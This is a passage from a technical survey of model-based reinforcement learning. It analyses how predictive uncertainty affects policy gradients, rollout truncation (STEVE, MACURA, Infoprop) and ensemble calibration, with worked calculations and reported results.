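The model trained on its own rollouts had twice the error after one step, but about 18 times less error after 100 steps. Its predicted distribution was also much closer to the true one. But on several simulated systems, its predicted range contained the true trajectory less often than a competing method's did, so it was still too confident there. Brunzema and colleagues did not use their networks to control a robot or compare them with ensembles or Gaussian processes, so the benefit for planning remains untested.

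## When growing uncertainty weakens the learning signal

Propagating uncertainty usually widens predictions as the horizon grows. Moerland and colleagues expect this to make the learning signal vanish, so that whatever the model cannot predict has no effect on the plan. A calculation for one predicted step only partly supports this. Moderate uncertainty can strengthen the signal and large uncertainty suppresses it, but with some reward functions uncertainty does neither.

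### The gradient of a saturating reward

Let x be the position relative to a target at 0, and let the reward be

r(x) = exp(−x²/2c²).

The reward is 1 at the target and almost flat at 0 more than a few widths c away. PILCO's default cost is one minus this reward. Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian state with mean d and standard deviation s.

Apart from a factor of c√(2π), the reward is the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance c². Averaging that density over the predicted state adds the two variances. With v = c² + s², the expected reward is therefore

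E[r] = (c/√v) exp(−d²/2v),

and the size of its gradient in d is

G = c·d·v^(−3/2)·exp(−d²/2v).

G measures how much the expected reward improves when a plan moves the average state slightly closer to the target. PILCO's simulated cart-pole provides realistic numbers. Deisenroth and colleagues used a pendulum 0.5 metres long, so its tip hangs 1 metre below the target, and they set the cost width to 0.25 metres. In one dimension, c = 0.25 and d = 1 give these values:

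| Standard deviation s | Expected reward | Gradient G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |

Without uncertainty, the gradient is tiny because the reward is almost flat four widths from the target. A spread of half a metre makes the gradient 54 times as large, since part of the distribution reaches the region where the reward changes. When the spread is very wide, only a small fraction of the distribution lies in that region, and moving the average hardly changes that fraction, so the gradient shrinks.

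The peak is where the derivative of ln G with respect to v is zero:

−3/(2v) + d²/(2v²) = 0, so v = d²/3.

In the example, the gradient peaks at a standard deviation s of 0.52. Beyond the peak it falls, eventually in proportion to 1/s³, so that doubling s divides it by eight. But it stays above its value without uncertainty until s exceeds about 3.5. If the distance d to the target is less than √3·c (0.43 here), any uncertainty weakens the gradient.

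The fall is steeper when the reward depends on several uncertain dimensions. With n of them and the same spread in each, the gradient is

cⁿ·d·v^(−n/2−1)·exp(−d²/2v),

which peaks at v = d²/(n + 2) and eventually falls as 1/s^(n+2). With four dimensions and s = 2 it is 0.00005, about 500 times smaller than in the table.

The derivative that Deisenroth and colleagues print appears to contain an error, and these results do not rely on it. Their formula for the expected cost E[c] agrees with the one above, but its derivative with respect to the mean has the leading factor −E[c] where it should have 1 − E[c]. At s = 10, the printed version would give a gradient that is about 39 times too large and pushes the state away from the target. The error is probably a misprint, since PILCO learned the task. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, derive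 the same Gaussian average for a value function built from bumps of this shape.

### Exploration far from the target, caution near it

A plan can change the spread of the outcome as well as its average. The expected reward responds to v as follows:

dE[r]/dv = E[r]·(d² − v)/(2v²).

This is positive as long as v is less than d². Far from the target, a less certain outcome has a higher expected reward because it might land in the rewarding region. At d = 1, the best standard deviation is 0.97, which gives an expected reward of 0.15, compared with 0.0003 at a standard deviation of zero. If the average state is within c of the target, any spread lowers the expected reward.

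Deisenroth and colleagues use this property to explain how PILCO explores without a separate exploration rule. Early in learning, most of the predicted spread comes from model uncertainty. While the predicted states are far from the target, minimising expected cost favours policies that visit regions where the model is uncertain. Running such a policy on the real system produces data from those regions, which narrows later predictions. Once the predicted states are close to the target, minimising the same cost favours policies with predictable outcomes.

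When uncertainty is very large, the remaining gradient mostly favours making the outcome more predictable. At s = 10, reducing the standard deviation by a small amount raises the expected reward about ten times as much as moving the average by the same amount. This helps if the controller can reduce the spread, for example by correcting deviations earlier, but the gradient contains little information about where the target is.

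### Rewards that do not flatten

With a quadratic cost x², the expected cost is

E[x²] = d² + s².

The expected quadratic cost is d² + s², so its gradient in d is 2d, whatever the spread s. The gradient in s is 2s, which grows without limit. With d = 1 and s = 10, the expected cost is 101, and the spread contributes 100 of it. Distant, uncertain steps then dominate the total instead of dropping out of it, and reducing uncertainty always lowers the expected cost, even far from the target. Deisenroth and colleagues chose a saturating cost partly for this reason. They argue that a quadratic cost concentrates on the worst deviation along the predicted trajectory, which makes the gradients less useful early in learning, when uncertainty is large.

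When the reward is proportional to the state, as when a robot earns reward in proportion to its forward speed, the expected reward depends only on the mean prediction. The spread has no direct effect, so an unreliable prediction counts as much as a reliable one with the same mean. Moerland and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if the reward is nearly flat over most of the range that the predictions cover, a condition they do not state.

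### Learning without model uncertainty

The first row of the table helps explain PILCO's cart-pole test, in which learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with model uncertainty and in none without it. Deisenroth and colleagues used moment matching and carried forward uncertainty about the starting state in both versions, so the versions differed only in whether they included the model's own uncertainty. Without it, the predictions ended far from the target and were too narrow to reach the region where the reward changes, so the policy gradient vanished.

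A later experiment suggests that the spread need not represent model uncertainty correctly, and the test does not show otherwise. *PIPPS* (Parmas et al., 2018) kept PILCO's Gaussian processes but replaced its prediction formulas with particles. One variant ignored model uncertainty and added only the noise that the model had learned from the data. It succeeded in 93% of cart-pole runs, compared with 99% for the same method with model uncertainty.

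Parmas and colleagues found this hard to explain. They suggest that where a Gaussian process has no data, it predicts that the controls have no effect, so a policy can succeed in the model only by keeping the particles near the data. They also point to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, who ignored model uncertainty and still succeeded in 85–90% of cart-pole runs using an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients.

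The calculation above suggests another explanation, since any source of spread can restore the gradient. In the 93% experiment, the sensors had errors of 1 centimetre and 1 degree, with larger errors in the velocities, so the learned noise may have spread the particles enough. In a nearly noise-free version of the task, Parmas and colleagues' main method succeeded in 82% of runs, and in 96% when they multiplied the variance of the model's noise by 100. They think the extra noise made the gradient easier to estimate. The two cart-pole experiments used different costs, noise levels and optimisers, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that both model uncertainty and other sources of spread can restore the gradient.

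### A vanishing gradient and a noisy estimate

PILCO calculates the gradient of its approximate objective exactly, so even a very small gradient has the right direction. A particle-based method has to estimate the gradient, and the noise in the estimate does not vanish along with the gradient.

In the one-dimensional example, the simplest estimate differentiates the reward at each particle's position and averages the results. When the distribution is wide, most particles contribute almost nothing, while the few near the target contribute large values of either sign. At s = 0.5, about six particles are enough to make the standard error as small as the true gradient. At s = 2 it takes about 850, and at s = 10 about 2.3 million. With 100 particles at s = 10, the standard error is about 150 times the true gradient.

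Unstable dynamics weaken the signal further. Suppose each step multiplies every deviation by L, and the spread is already wide at the start. After t steps, the effect of a change in the first action on the average state has grown by a factor of L^t, and so has the spread. If the average distance to the target stays the same, the expected gradient with respect to that action shrinks as 1/L^(2t). The standard deviation of one particle's estimate grows as L^(t/2), because fewer particles end near the target but those that do contribute derivatives L^t times as large. For L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the true gradient becomes about 14,000 times smaller and its estimate 11 times noisier, so an engineer who looked only at the size of the estimates would wrongly conclude that the signal was exploding.

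Parmas and colleagues observed such noise on the cart-pole. They predicted trajectories with 1,000 particles and changed the policy's parameters step by step in one random direction, measuring the gradient at each step. The gradient was well behaved at one end, but at the other its variance was about 400,000 times larger, and they estimated that an accurate value there would take some 400 million particles. Following such a gradient amounts to a random walk. Two other ways of estimating the gradient indicated that the true objective was smooth, so the noise came from differentiating individual trajectories, in which tiny changes of state led to very different outcomes. Parmas and colleagues call this the curse of chaos.

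Earlier researchers blamed poor local solutions for the failure of particles in PILCO. Parmas and colleagues concluded that noisy gradients were the main cause, and they tested three remedies.

- Gaussian resampling, the refit that Deep PILCO applies at every step, made both the objective and its gradient smooth.
- The likelihood-ratio gradient does not differentiate the return. It measures how a change in the policy would alter the probability of each sampled transition, and weights this by how far the later costs differ from their average. Its noise depends on the spread of the returns, not on how sensitive they are to the state. Sharing information between particles reduces the noise further.
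- Total propagation works backwards through the rollout and calculates both kinds of gradient at every step. It weights each by the inverse of its variance across particles and passes the combination to the previous step. Where the differentiated gradient is a million times noisier, it gets about a millionth of the weight, but it can still contribute over short stretches.

The table gives success rates over 100 runs per setting, with 300 particles for every method except PILCO. The angle cost allows one correct direction for the swing-up, while the tip cost allows two. The noise level multiplies the variance of the sensor errors.

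| Task | PILCO | Differentiated particles | Gaussian resampling | Likelihood ratio | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, angle cost, noise 1 | 79% | 74% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, angle cost, noise 9 | 37% | 44% | 34% | 86% | 83% |
| Cart-pole, tip cost, noise 1 | 73% | 15% | 68% | 28% | 48% |
| Unicycle | 91% | 80% | 96% | 47% | 94% |

The likelihood ratio and total propagation held up far better than the other methods as noise increased. But PILCO and Gaussian resampling did best with the tip cost, probably because a single Gaussian forces the policy to commit to one side. Better gradients alone did not solve the problem of choosing between two routes. The plain differentiated gradient still succeeded in 74% of runs on the first task, so its noise did not always prevent learning.

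Sampling noise can also make a method that only compares actions prefer the worse one. Sharma and Precup give an example with two actions whose true expected values are 0.057 and 0.025. When the value function has a narrow peak, an average over a few samples often ranks the worse action higher. In their experiments on a pendulum swing-up with noisy sensors, averaging over 16 samples worked better than averaging over 4, but exact averaging over the predicted next state learned faster and reached a higher return. A version that used only the mean predicted next state did much worse.

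Sharma and Precup's method averages over one predicted step and queries the model only at recorded states and actions. They restricted the queries because exact averaging removes the noise but not the model's errors, which could then appear as systematic optimism. The method stays close to the data and accounts for uncertainty only within each step, so its results provide little evidence about long rollouts.

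### Gradients through long learned rollouts

A gradient can also vanish or explode when the model has no uncertainty at all. Let f be the dynamics model and π the policy. A small change in the state at one step changes the next state by the factor

∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s),

as *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* sets out, and the effect of an early action contains the product of these factors over all later steps. If every factor is 0.9, the product after 50 steps is 0.005. If every factor is 1.1, it is 117. This kind of vanishing reflects how strongly the predicted system forgets its past and has no necessary connection with missing data. A small gradient is therefore not evidence that the planner has recognised the limits of its model.

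A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) compared learned dynamics with the true simulator. On the half-cheetah, the standard deviation of the policy gradient exploded at horizons of 3 or more with the simulator, but only at 20 or more with the learned model. This may be because the learned networks smooth over the abrupt contacts of the real dynamics. Returns fell at longer horizons in both cases, so model error can't fully explain why long rollouts fail.

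The most common remedy is to differentiate through fewer steps. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, which differentiates through a short window and uses a separately trained value function to estimate the return after it. The method in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise differentiates through T model steps and adds a value estimate at the end. This controls the gradient, but as usual with bootstrapping, these methods depend more on the value estimate.

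*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* removes the chain of repeated model predictions from the gradient calculation. Its policy proposes several actions at once, and its model predicts all the resulting states in a single call. On simulated humanoid tasks, its gradients were much steadier than those of a comparable step-by-step method. Replacing its model with a step-by-step one, while keeping the multi-action policy, reduced the score for walking from 954 to 22 and for running from 629 to 10.

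Such a large drop is surprising because the main experiments used a horizon of only three steps. The step-by-step model also accumulated more prediction error, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this error from that of growing uncertainty. The single-call model performed best at horizons of two and four, then declined at five, where direct prediction became less accurate.

Planning over longer horizons can fail even when model error doesn't affect the score. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) planned with models that predict compressed representations of images, and counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal in the learned model. The task was to push a T-shaped block into position, with 500 trials per setting. The sampling planner in the table tries many action sequences and refines the best ones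 without gradients.

| Horizon | Sampling | Gradient through the whole rollout | Psenka and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

All three planners performed worse, including the one that uses no gradients. Successful plans often have to move away from the goal first, so a planner can get stuck even with an accurate gradient.

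Psenka and colleagues let the optimiser adjust each intermediate state separately, with a penalty when neighbouring states are inconsistent with the model. Their planner adds random noise to these states to escape poor solutions. It also blocks gradients through the model's state inputs, because they found that an imperceptible change in a state could make the model predict that the goal was one step away. The optimiser can exploit such errors by following those gradients. Allowing the gradients lowered success at horizon 40 from 59.0% to 46.6%.

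The paper also proves that no differentiable objective can both ignore the state gradients entirely and guarantee plans that obey the model. The planner therefore occasionally takes ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout. Without these steps, success fell to 1.6%.

### When a vanished signal protects the planner

Losing the learning signal from later steps can protect a planner if useful rewards lie within the range the model can predict. Suppose a robot can use reliable predictions to improve its next ten steps, but its later predictions cover almost the whole state space. If the reward saturates and its average is computed exactly, the later steps add nearly the same amount to every plan that is similarly uncertain about them. The choice between those plans then depends on the reliable steps, as Moerland and colleagues expect.

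This fails if the estimated uncertainty is small where the model is wrong, because the planner then follows a strong gradient in the wrong direction. The gradient estimate must also be accurate enough that steps far in the future have little effect on it. In the earlier example, 100 particles at s = 10 leave noise of about 0.04 in the gradient of each step. If the errors are independent, the noise over 20 such steps adds up to about 0.17, more than half the gradient of 0.29 from one well-predicted step. Unstable dynamics could make this noise much larger.

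If the only reward lies beyond the model's reliable range, learning stops when the signal vanishes. For example, a model trained on random pushes of a cart-pole cannot reliably predict what happens near the upright position, so an agent that ignores uncertain states cannot improve its swing-up. The agent needs predictions with a spread moderate enough to reach the target region, a value function that extends the signal, or some other reason to explore.

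Before the learning signal vanishes, moderate uncertainty can also lead the planner to prefer uncertain plans. A plan that is certain to end 1 metre from the target has an expected reward of 0.0003, while one with the same average end position but a standard deviation of 1 metre has an expected reward of 0.15, so the planner chooses the uncertain plan. An agent that can test this plan will learn something even if the plan fails. In offline reinforcement learning, no new data will correct the model, and the preference for uncertainty may remain. This is one reason to penalise uncertainty explicitly.

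The effect reverses when the narrow bump is a hazard instead of a target. Passing an obstacle at a known distance of 0.25 metres, one width away, has an expected penalty of 0.61. If the standard deviation is 10 metres, the expected penalty falls to 0.025, because the obstacle covers only a small part of the area where the robot might be. The planner can then rate a dangerous route as safe because its predictions of where the route leads are so uncertain. Moderate uncertainty makes a plan that passes further away look worse, since it raises the predicted chance of a collision. This may be why, in obstacle experiments that Deisenroth and colleagues describe, PILCO kept its distance while its model was uncertain and never hit an obstacle, even during training.

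## Letting uncertainty decide how long a model rollout runs

PILCO and PETS use model uncertainty to judge plans that may lead far from the data. An agent can also use this uncertainty to stay near the data, by relying on a rollout only while the uncertainty is low. MBPO sets its rollout length in advance, so a rollout through familiar states ends as early as one that has left them. Several later methods set the length separately for each rollout. These methods suit agents that still collect data, because new data can enlarge the region where the model is reliable.

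### Weighting predictions of different lengths

To update an action value, an agent needs a target to move it towards. Suppose it has recorded a transition with reward r and next state s₀. It can continue from s₀ with its model for i steps and then bootstrap, which gives the target

T_i = r + γr₁ + … + γ^i r_i + γ^(i+1) Q(s_i, a_i).

When i = 0, this is the usual model-free target. Model-based value expansion (MVE) uses one fixed length, but the best length varies between tasks. The MVE experiments used ten steps for the half-cheetah and three for the two-legged walker.

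Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, introduced STEVE, which combines all the lengths up to a maximum. STEVE trains separate ensembles of dynamics models, reward models and value functions. For each length, it calculates the target with every combination of their members, then takes the average T̄_i and the variance V_i. The final target is

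T = Σ w_i T̄_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/V_i.

For example, four lengths might give these results:

| Model steps | Average target | Variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 3% |

The combined target is 12.3, while a plain average would be 13.75. The one-step target gets the most weight because the value functions' estimates differ for the starting state and the models' predictions differ for the third step.

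The formula comes from minimising the combined target's expected squared error, which equals its squared bias plus its variance. If the candidate targets are independent and the weights add up to one, the variance is Σ w_i²V_i, which is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/V_i. The candidates are correlated, because they share models and the early steps of each rollout. Buckman and colleagues ignored these correlations to save computation, which slightly reduced performance. They also ignored the bias, because they found no reliable way to estimate it.

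Ignoring the bias is the more serious weakness. Suppose the members in the example all made the same mistake about the third step, so that the three-step target was still 20 but its variance was only 0.1. The three-step target would then receive 85% of the weight and raise the combined target to 18.8.

In a small test problem with a deliberately noisy model, MVE diverged, while STEVE found the correct values about twice as fast as learning without a model did. Buckman and colleagues also compared STEVE with model-free and other model-based methods on simulated robots, running each experiment four times. STEVE's advantage was largest on the hardest tasks, including several with humanoids, where no other method learned much within 5 million frames.

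### Selective planning with a small model

A model can also be wrong because its network is too small to represent the dynamics, however much data it has. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) calls this model inadequacy and tests its effects on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast that swings on a bar, using dynamics networks of 128, 64, 16 and 4 hidden units. MVE could speed up learning with the two larger networks but severely damaged it with the two smaller ones.

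Their remedy, selective MVE, uses a network that predicts a variance σ² along with each state. If e is the prediction error, the network's training loss is

e²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

which is smallest when σ² = e². A network that cannot fit some region can therefore lower its loss by predicting a large variance there, even if the environment has no randomness. Selective MVE adds up these variances along the rollout and gives the h-step target a weight proportional to

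exp(−(σ₁² + … + σ_h²)/τ),

where τ, set to 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly uncertainty counts. If the variances of the first three steps are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, the three targets get 52%, 47% and 0.3% of the weight. The sum never falls, so one very uncertain step also suppresses all longer targets.

Even with four hidden units, selective MVE learned faster than the same agent without a model and reached the same final performance. It automatically gave longer targets less weight when the network was smaller.

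### Stopping where the ensemble disagrees

Dyna-style methods store predicted transitions as training data, so they need to decide which predictions to keep. MACURA, which Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, built on MBPO, stops each rollout separately:

1. Start several hundred rollouts from stored real states and predict one step with each.
2. Measure how much the ensemble's members disagree about each prediction, and take the value that 95% of the rollouts stay below.
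3. Average this value over all rounds so far and multiply it by a factor ξ. The result is the threshold κ.
4. Continue each rollout until its disagreement reaches κ or it has run for ten steps. Discard the prediction that reached the threshold.
5. Update the policy more often when the rollouts have produced more data.

The disagreement measure compares the predicted Gaussians of every pair of members. For one state variable and two members with the same predicted standard deviation σ, it reduces to

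(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²).

The same difference between the members' means therefore gives a larger measure when they predict less noise. If their means differ by 1, the measure is 0.5 when σ is 0.5 and 12.5 when σ is 0.1.

Stopping at a threshold limits the error of each step, but not the total. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality in the permitted region. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the return collected during a rollout of n steps differs between the two by at most

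2r_max δ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + nγ^(n−1)).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1 r_max over ten steps, in which the agent can earn at most 9.6 r_max. Over a hundred steps it is 54 r_max out of a possible 63, so MACURA still needs its fixed limit of ten steps. Like MBPO's bounds, it is uninformative when the environment is deterministic.

On the standard robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, with the largest gains on the humanoid and the ant. Its final performance was also often better than that of model-free SAC. Part of the advantage came from better exploration, because MACURA added correlated random noise to the actions it took in the simulator, while MBPO added none in the main comparison. With the same noise and a carefully tuned rollout schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks.

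On the humanoid task, a large threshold ξ let the policy exploit model errors, but a very small one also destabilised learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that a small ξ leaves only a narrow range of training data, which the critic then overfits. They consider ξ easy to tune because a wide range of values works on each task, but the values they used ranged from 0.3 for the walker to 30 for the hopper.

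An agent can apply a similar rule while it trains the dynamics model. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model of a four-legged robot on its own rollouts and ended each batch of rollouts when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold. Rollouts became longer as the model improved. Compared with training on a fixed 32 steps, this used about 72% fewer rollout steps and reduced the error of 160-step predictions from 0.429 to 0.389. Training on a fixed eight steps gave a lower error over 32 steps (0.274 against 0.288) but a higher one over 160 steps (0.458). When they estimated uncertainty with dropout instead of an ensemble, the rule clearly took effect only at a dropout rate of 80%. At lower rates, most rollouts stopped at the minimum of four steps.

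In *Plan To Predict*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) object that rules of this kind react only after a rollout has reached an uncertain region. They train the model to minimise its total error over the following steps under the current policy. If two next states seem possible and one leads to a region the model predicts badly, the model learns to predict the other more often. This outperformed earlier methods on several robot tasks. But if both states occur in the real environment, favouring the more predictable one distorts their probabilities, and a policy trained on the rollouts may be unprepared for the other.

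### Separating noise from model error

MBPO and MACURA generate each prediction by choosing a random member of the ensemble and sampling from its Gaussian. The sampled states vary both because the environment is noisy and because the members disagree. The policy is therefore trained in a more random environment than the real one, and the extra randomness carries into every later step of the rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop to remove this extra randomness.

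The method is easiest to follow with one state variable. Let the E members of the ensemble predict means μ_e and variances σ_e².

1. Estimate what the real environment would do. The estimated variance and mean of the next state are

 σ̄² = 1/[(1/E) Σ 1/σ_e²] and μ̄ = σ̄² × (1/E) Σ μ_e/σ_e²,

 so members that predict less noise count for more.

2. Estimate the model error from the disagreement between members, σ_Δ² = (1/E) Σ (μ_e − μ̄)².
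3. Choose a random member and draw a next state ŝ from its Gaussian, as MBPO does.
4. Treat ŝ as an inaccurate measurement of the state the real environment would have reached. The standard formula for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement, known as a Kalman update, gives a Gaussian with

 mean μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and variance σ̃² = (1 − K)σ̄², where K = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σ_Δ²).

5. Draw the next state of the rollout from this Gaussian.

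Suppose μ̄ = 1, the environment's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the members disagree with a standard deviation of 0.2, so K is 0.2. If the sampled member gives ŝ = 1.3, Infoprop attributes most of the deviation to model error and moves the mean only to 1.06.

Across many samples, the mean in step 4 has variance Kσ̄², and step 5 adds (1 − K)σ̄². The total is σ̄², so the rollout contains only the estimated noise of the environment. Drawing directly from a Gaussian with mean μ̄ and variance σ̄² would give the same distribution. The method goes through ŝ because this lets it measure how much model error obscures the real outcome.

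That measure is the entropy of the Gaussian in step 4. It is the average number of bits needed to specify the real next state, rounded to steps of size Δ, once ŝ is known:

H = ½ log₂(2πe σ̃²) − log₂ Δ.

With a perfect model, ŝ identifies the real next state, so no further information is needed to specify it. The next table gives the information loss for environmental noise of 0.1 and Δ = 0.01.

| Disagreement σ_Δ | Total spread of the model's samples | Remaining uncertainty σ̃ | Information loss H |
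|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 5.2 bits |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.4 bits |

The loss levels off because the remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the environment's noise. Raising disagreement from 0.2 to 1.0 adds less than 0.2 bits. Once the members disagree by more than the predicted noise, H is nearly the same for a doubtful prediction as for a worthless one.

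### Infoprop's two stopping rules

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the total information loss along a rollout is the sum of the losses at each step. Infoprop therefore checks both the latest step and the whole path. After each round of model training, it calculates H for every recorded transition and derives two limits from these values. It ends a rollout when

- the loss at one step exceeds the 99% quantile, the value that 99% of the recorded transitions stay below, or
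- the accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1% quantile, which corresponds to 100 steps of exceptionally precise prediction.

If the two quantiles are 5.2 and 3 bits, for example, the accumulated limit is 300 bits. A rollout that loses 4 bits per step can continue for 75 steps, while one that loses 5.3 bits in a single step stops immediately. Infoprop applies the limits to each state variable separately and stops the rollout when any variable exceeds either limit.

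The permitted rollout length also depends on the rounding. Doubling Δ lowers every H by one bit, so in the example the accumulated limit falls to 200 bits and the loss per step falls to 3 bits. The rollout then stops after 66 steps instead of 75. The one-step rule avoids this problem because its limit falls by the same amount as the losses.

### What Infoprop achieved and where it failed

Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced MBPO's rollouts with Infoprop's and tested the resulting algorithm on the half-cheetah, walker, hopper and ant, with five runs per task. It matched or outperformed MACURA, and it clearly outperformed MBPO in both learning speed and final performance. It also outperformed SAC with a fraction of the real data. Its rollouts were much longer than MBPO's and MACURA's on every task except the ant.

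A comparison of long-rollout quality used the hopper, with a maximum length of 100 steps for all three methods. MBPO's predictions spread widely because it continued every rollout regardless of uncertainty. MACURA's predictions were better at first but drifted away from the real distribution over long horizons, because it neither removes model error from the samples nor adds up the uncertainty. Infoprop's predictions stayed consistent with the real data throughout. The comparison plots only one state variable, so it does not show how large the difference is across the whole state.

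On the humanoid task, Infoprop learned more slowly than MACURA and became unstable late in training. The predicted data still matched the real data at that point, so bad rollouts were probably not the cause. The critic's training error peaked when performance dropped, and more frequent updates made the instability appear earlier. On the ant task, rollouts became shorter during training, which suggests that the dynamics model had overfitted its earliest data.

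In a further test on the hopper, lowering the one-step quantile from 99% to 97% made learning unstable, even though it produced the cleanest data. Raising it to 99.99% made learning more stable. Normalising the signals inside the actor and critic networks made learning stable even at 97%. As with MACURA's small values of ξ, the critic probably overfits when its data are accurate but narrow, so better rollouts improve the policy only if the learner can use them.

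*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop rollouts to train a filter that keeps an agent from taking unsafe actions. For offline learning, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the fixed maximum length and ends each rollout based only on an uncertainty quantile.

### Why the same spread can be right or wrong

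Infoprop removes the spread that PILCO and PETS deliberately include. The two approaches serve different purposes. To account for what might happen, a planner must consider every environment consistent with its data, whereas a policy that learns from predicted transitions needs each one to resemble a real transition.

The robot boat from the earlier example drifts sideways at a constant rate, which the agent estimates as zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. Suppose gusts also move the boat at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step.

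| Source of the trajectories | Random movement per step | Spread of positions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The real boat | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| One model kept for each rollout | 0.05 | 10 |
| A new model at every step | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Infoprop | 0.05 | 0.5 |

As before, the correct belief about where the boat might end up comes only from keeping the same model throughout each rollout. Drawing a new model at every step understates the uncertainty in the boat's final position and makes the gusts look more than twice as strong as they are.

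Infoprop reproduces the real randomness, but its rollouts do not reflect the unknown drift. If the true drift is 0.1, the real boat will be about 10 units to the side after 100 steps, while Infoprop's rollouts will cluster around zero. The stopping rules may not help, because they compare each prediction with the recorded data. If the drift is equally uncertain everywhere, every transition has the same information loss, and Infoprop will let the rollout run for the full 100 steps. Its data are suitable for training a policy, but an agent should not use their spread to judge how risky a plan is.

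An agent can also train a policy on the full range of possible environments, provided each trajectory comes from only one of them. Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, draw a dynamics model from the agent's belief at the start of each simulated trajectory and keep it to the end. Their policy has a memory of past states and actions, so it can learn to recognise which environment it is in. On the boat, it could observe the drift for a few steps and then correct for it. A policy without memory would need one response that works tolerably well for every possible drift.

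The spread between models can also enter the objective directly. In *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization*, Vuong and Tran (2019) simulate a whole trajectory with each member of an ensemble, which gives several estimates of a policy's value. They then maximise their average plus c times their standard deviation. The agent seeks uncertain outcomes if c is positive and avoids them if c is negative.

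### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

All these methods depend on uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. Infoprop assumes that, where it uses the model, the ensemble's average is unbiased and its members do not underestimate the environment's noise. The first assumption fails if the members share an error.

How an algorithm measures disagreement can also hide errors. M2AC, an earlier method that adapts rollout length, compares one randomly chosen ensemble member with a Gaussian that merges all the others. In the MACURA study, Frauenknecht and colleagues mapped this measure for a simulated pendulum whose true dynamics they knew. The measure was noisy, and it was low near the upright resting position, where the model's error was high. MACURA's measure, which compares every pair of members, matched the true error much better with the same ensemble. When the researchers used M2AC's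 measure in MACURA on the humanoid task, learning diverged.

Singh identified two design flaws that make the quadruped model's ensemble overconfident. First, its five members share most of their network and differ only in their final layers. They can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on, so an error in that part affects them all.

Second, the training loss drives each member's predicted noise towards zero. The software draws a prediction μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. On average this penalty is

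(y − μ)² + σ²,

which is always smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the data are. The loss that Abbas and colleagues used instead makes σ² match the squared error. Two networks can therefore both output a variance, although only one of them has learned anything about its errors.

### Models too simple for the dynamics

More data normally makes an ensemble's members agree, but a network that is too small can converge to the wrong answer. Abbas and colleagues showed this by fitting networks of different sizes to a wavy curve with 5,000 training points. The largest network fitted the curve, and its ensemble disagreed mainly outside the training range, as it should. The smaller networks missed parts of the curve, and the learned variance reliably showed where, while ensembles and dropout did not.

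On Acrobot, too, selective MVE did as well early in training with ensemble disagreement as with the learned variance, but its performance then collapsed. With an ensemble of 20 networks of four hidden units each, disagreement became less correlated with the true error during training, while the learned variance became more correlated with it. The sum of disagreement and learned variance tracked the error best throughout.

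Methods that interpret the learned variance as environmental noise have a problem when their networks lack the capacity to represent the dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that MACURA's networks have enough. If they do not, they will predict extra variance where they fit badly, and because MACURA divides disagreement by this variance, the predictions there will look more certain. Infoprop would reproduce the extra variance in its rollouts as if it were real noise. A larger network should fix this, but you cannot tell from the uncertainty estimate alone that you need one.

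### Calibration over many steps

An uncertainty estimate can get the size of the errors wrong without harming some methods. If every variance is too small by the same factor, STEVE's weights do not change, and MACURA's threshold shrinks along with the disagreement. Selective MVE is more sensitive to scale because it compares the variance with a fixed τ.

But the factor usually depends on the horizon. In Singh's study of the quadruped model, the error grew faster than the disagreement as predictions became longer. If STEVE's variances had this flaw, STEVE would give long rollouts too much weight. Singh also tried multiplying the disagreement by a separate correction factor for each horizon, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. For the published model, 68% of errors then fell within one standard deviation, as they should, but too few fell within two, so large errors were still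 more common than predicted.

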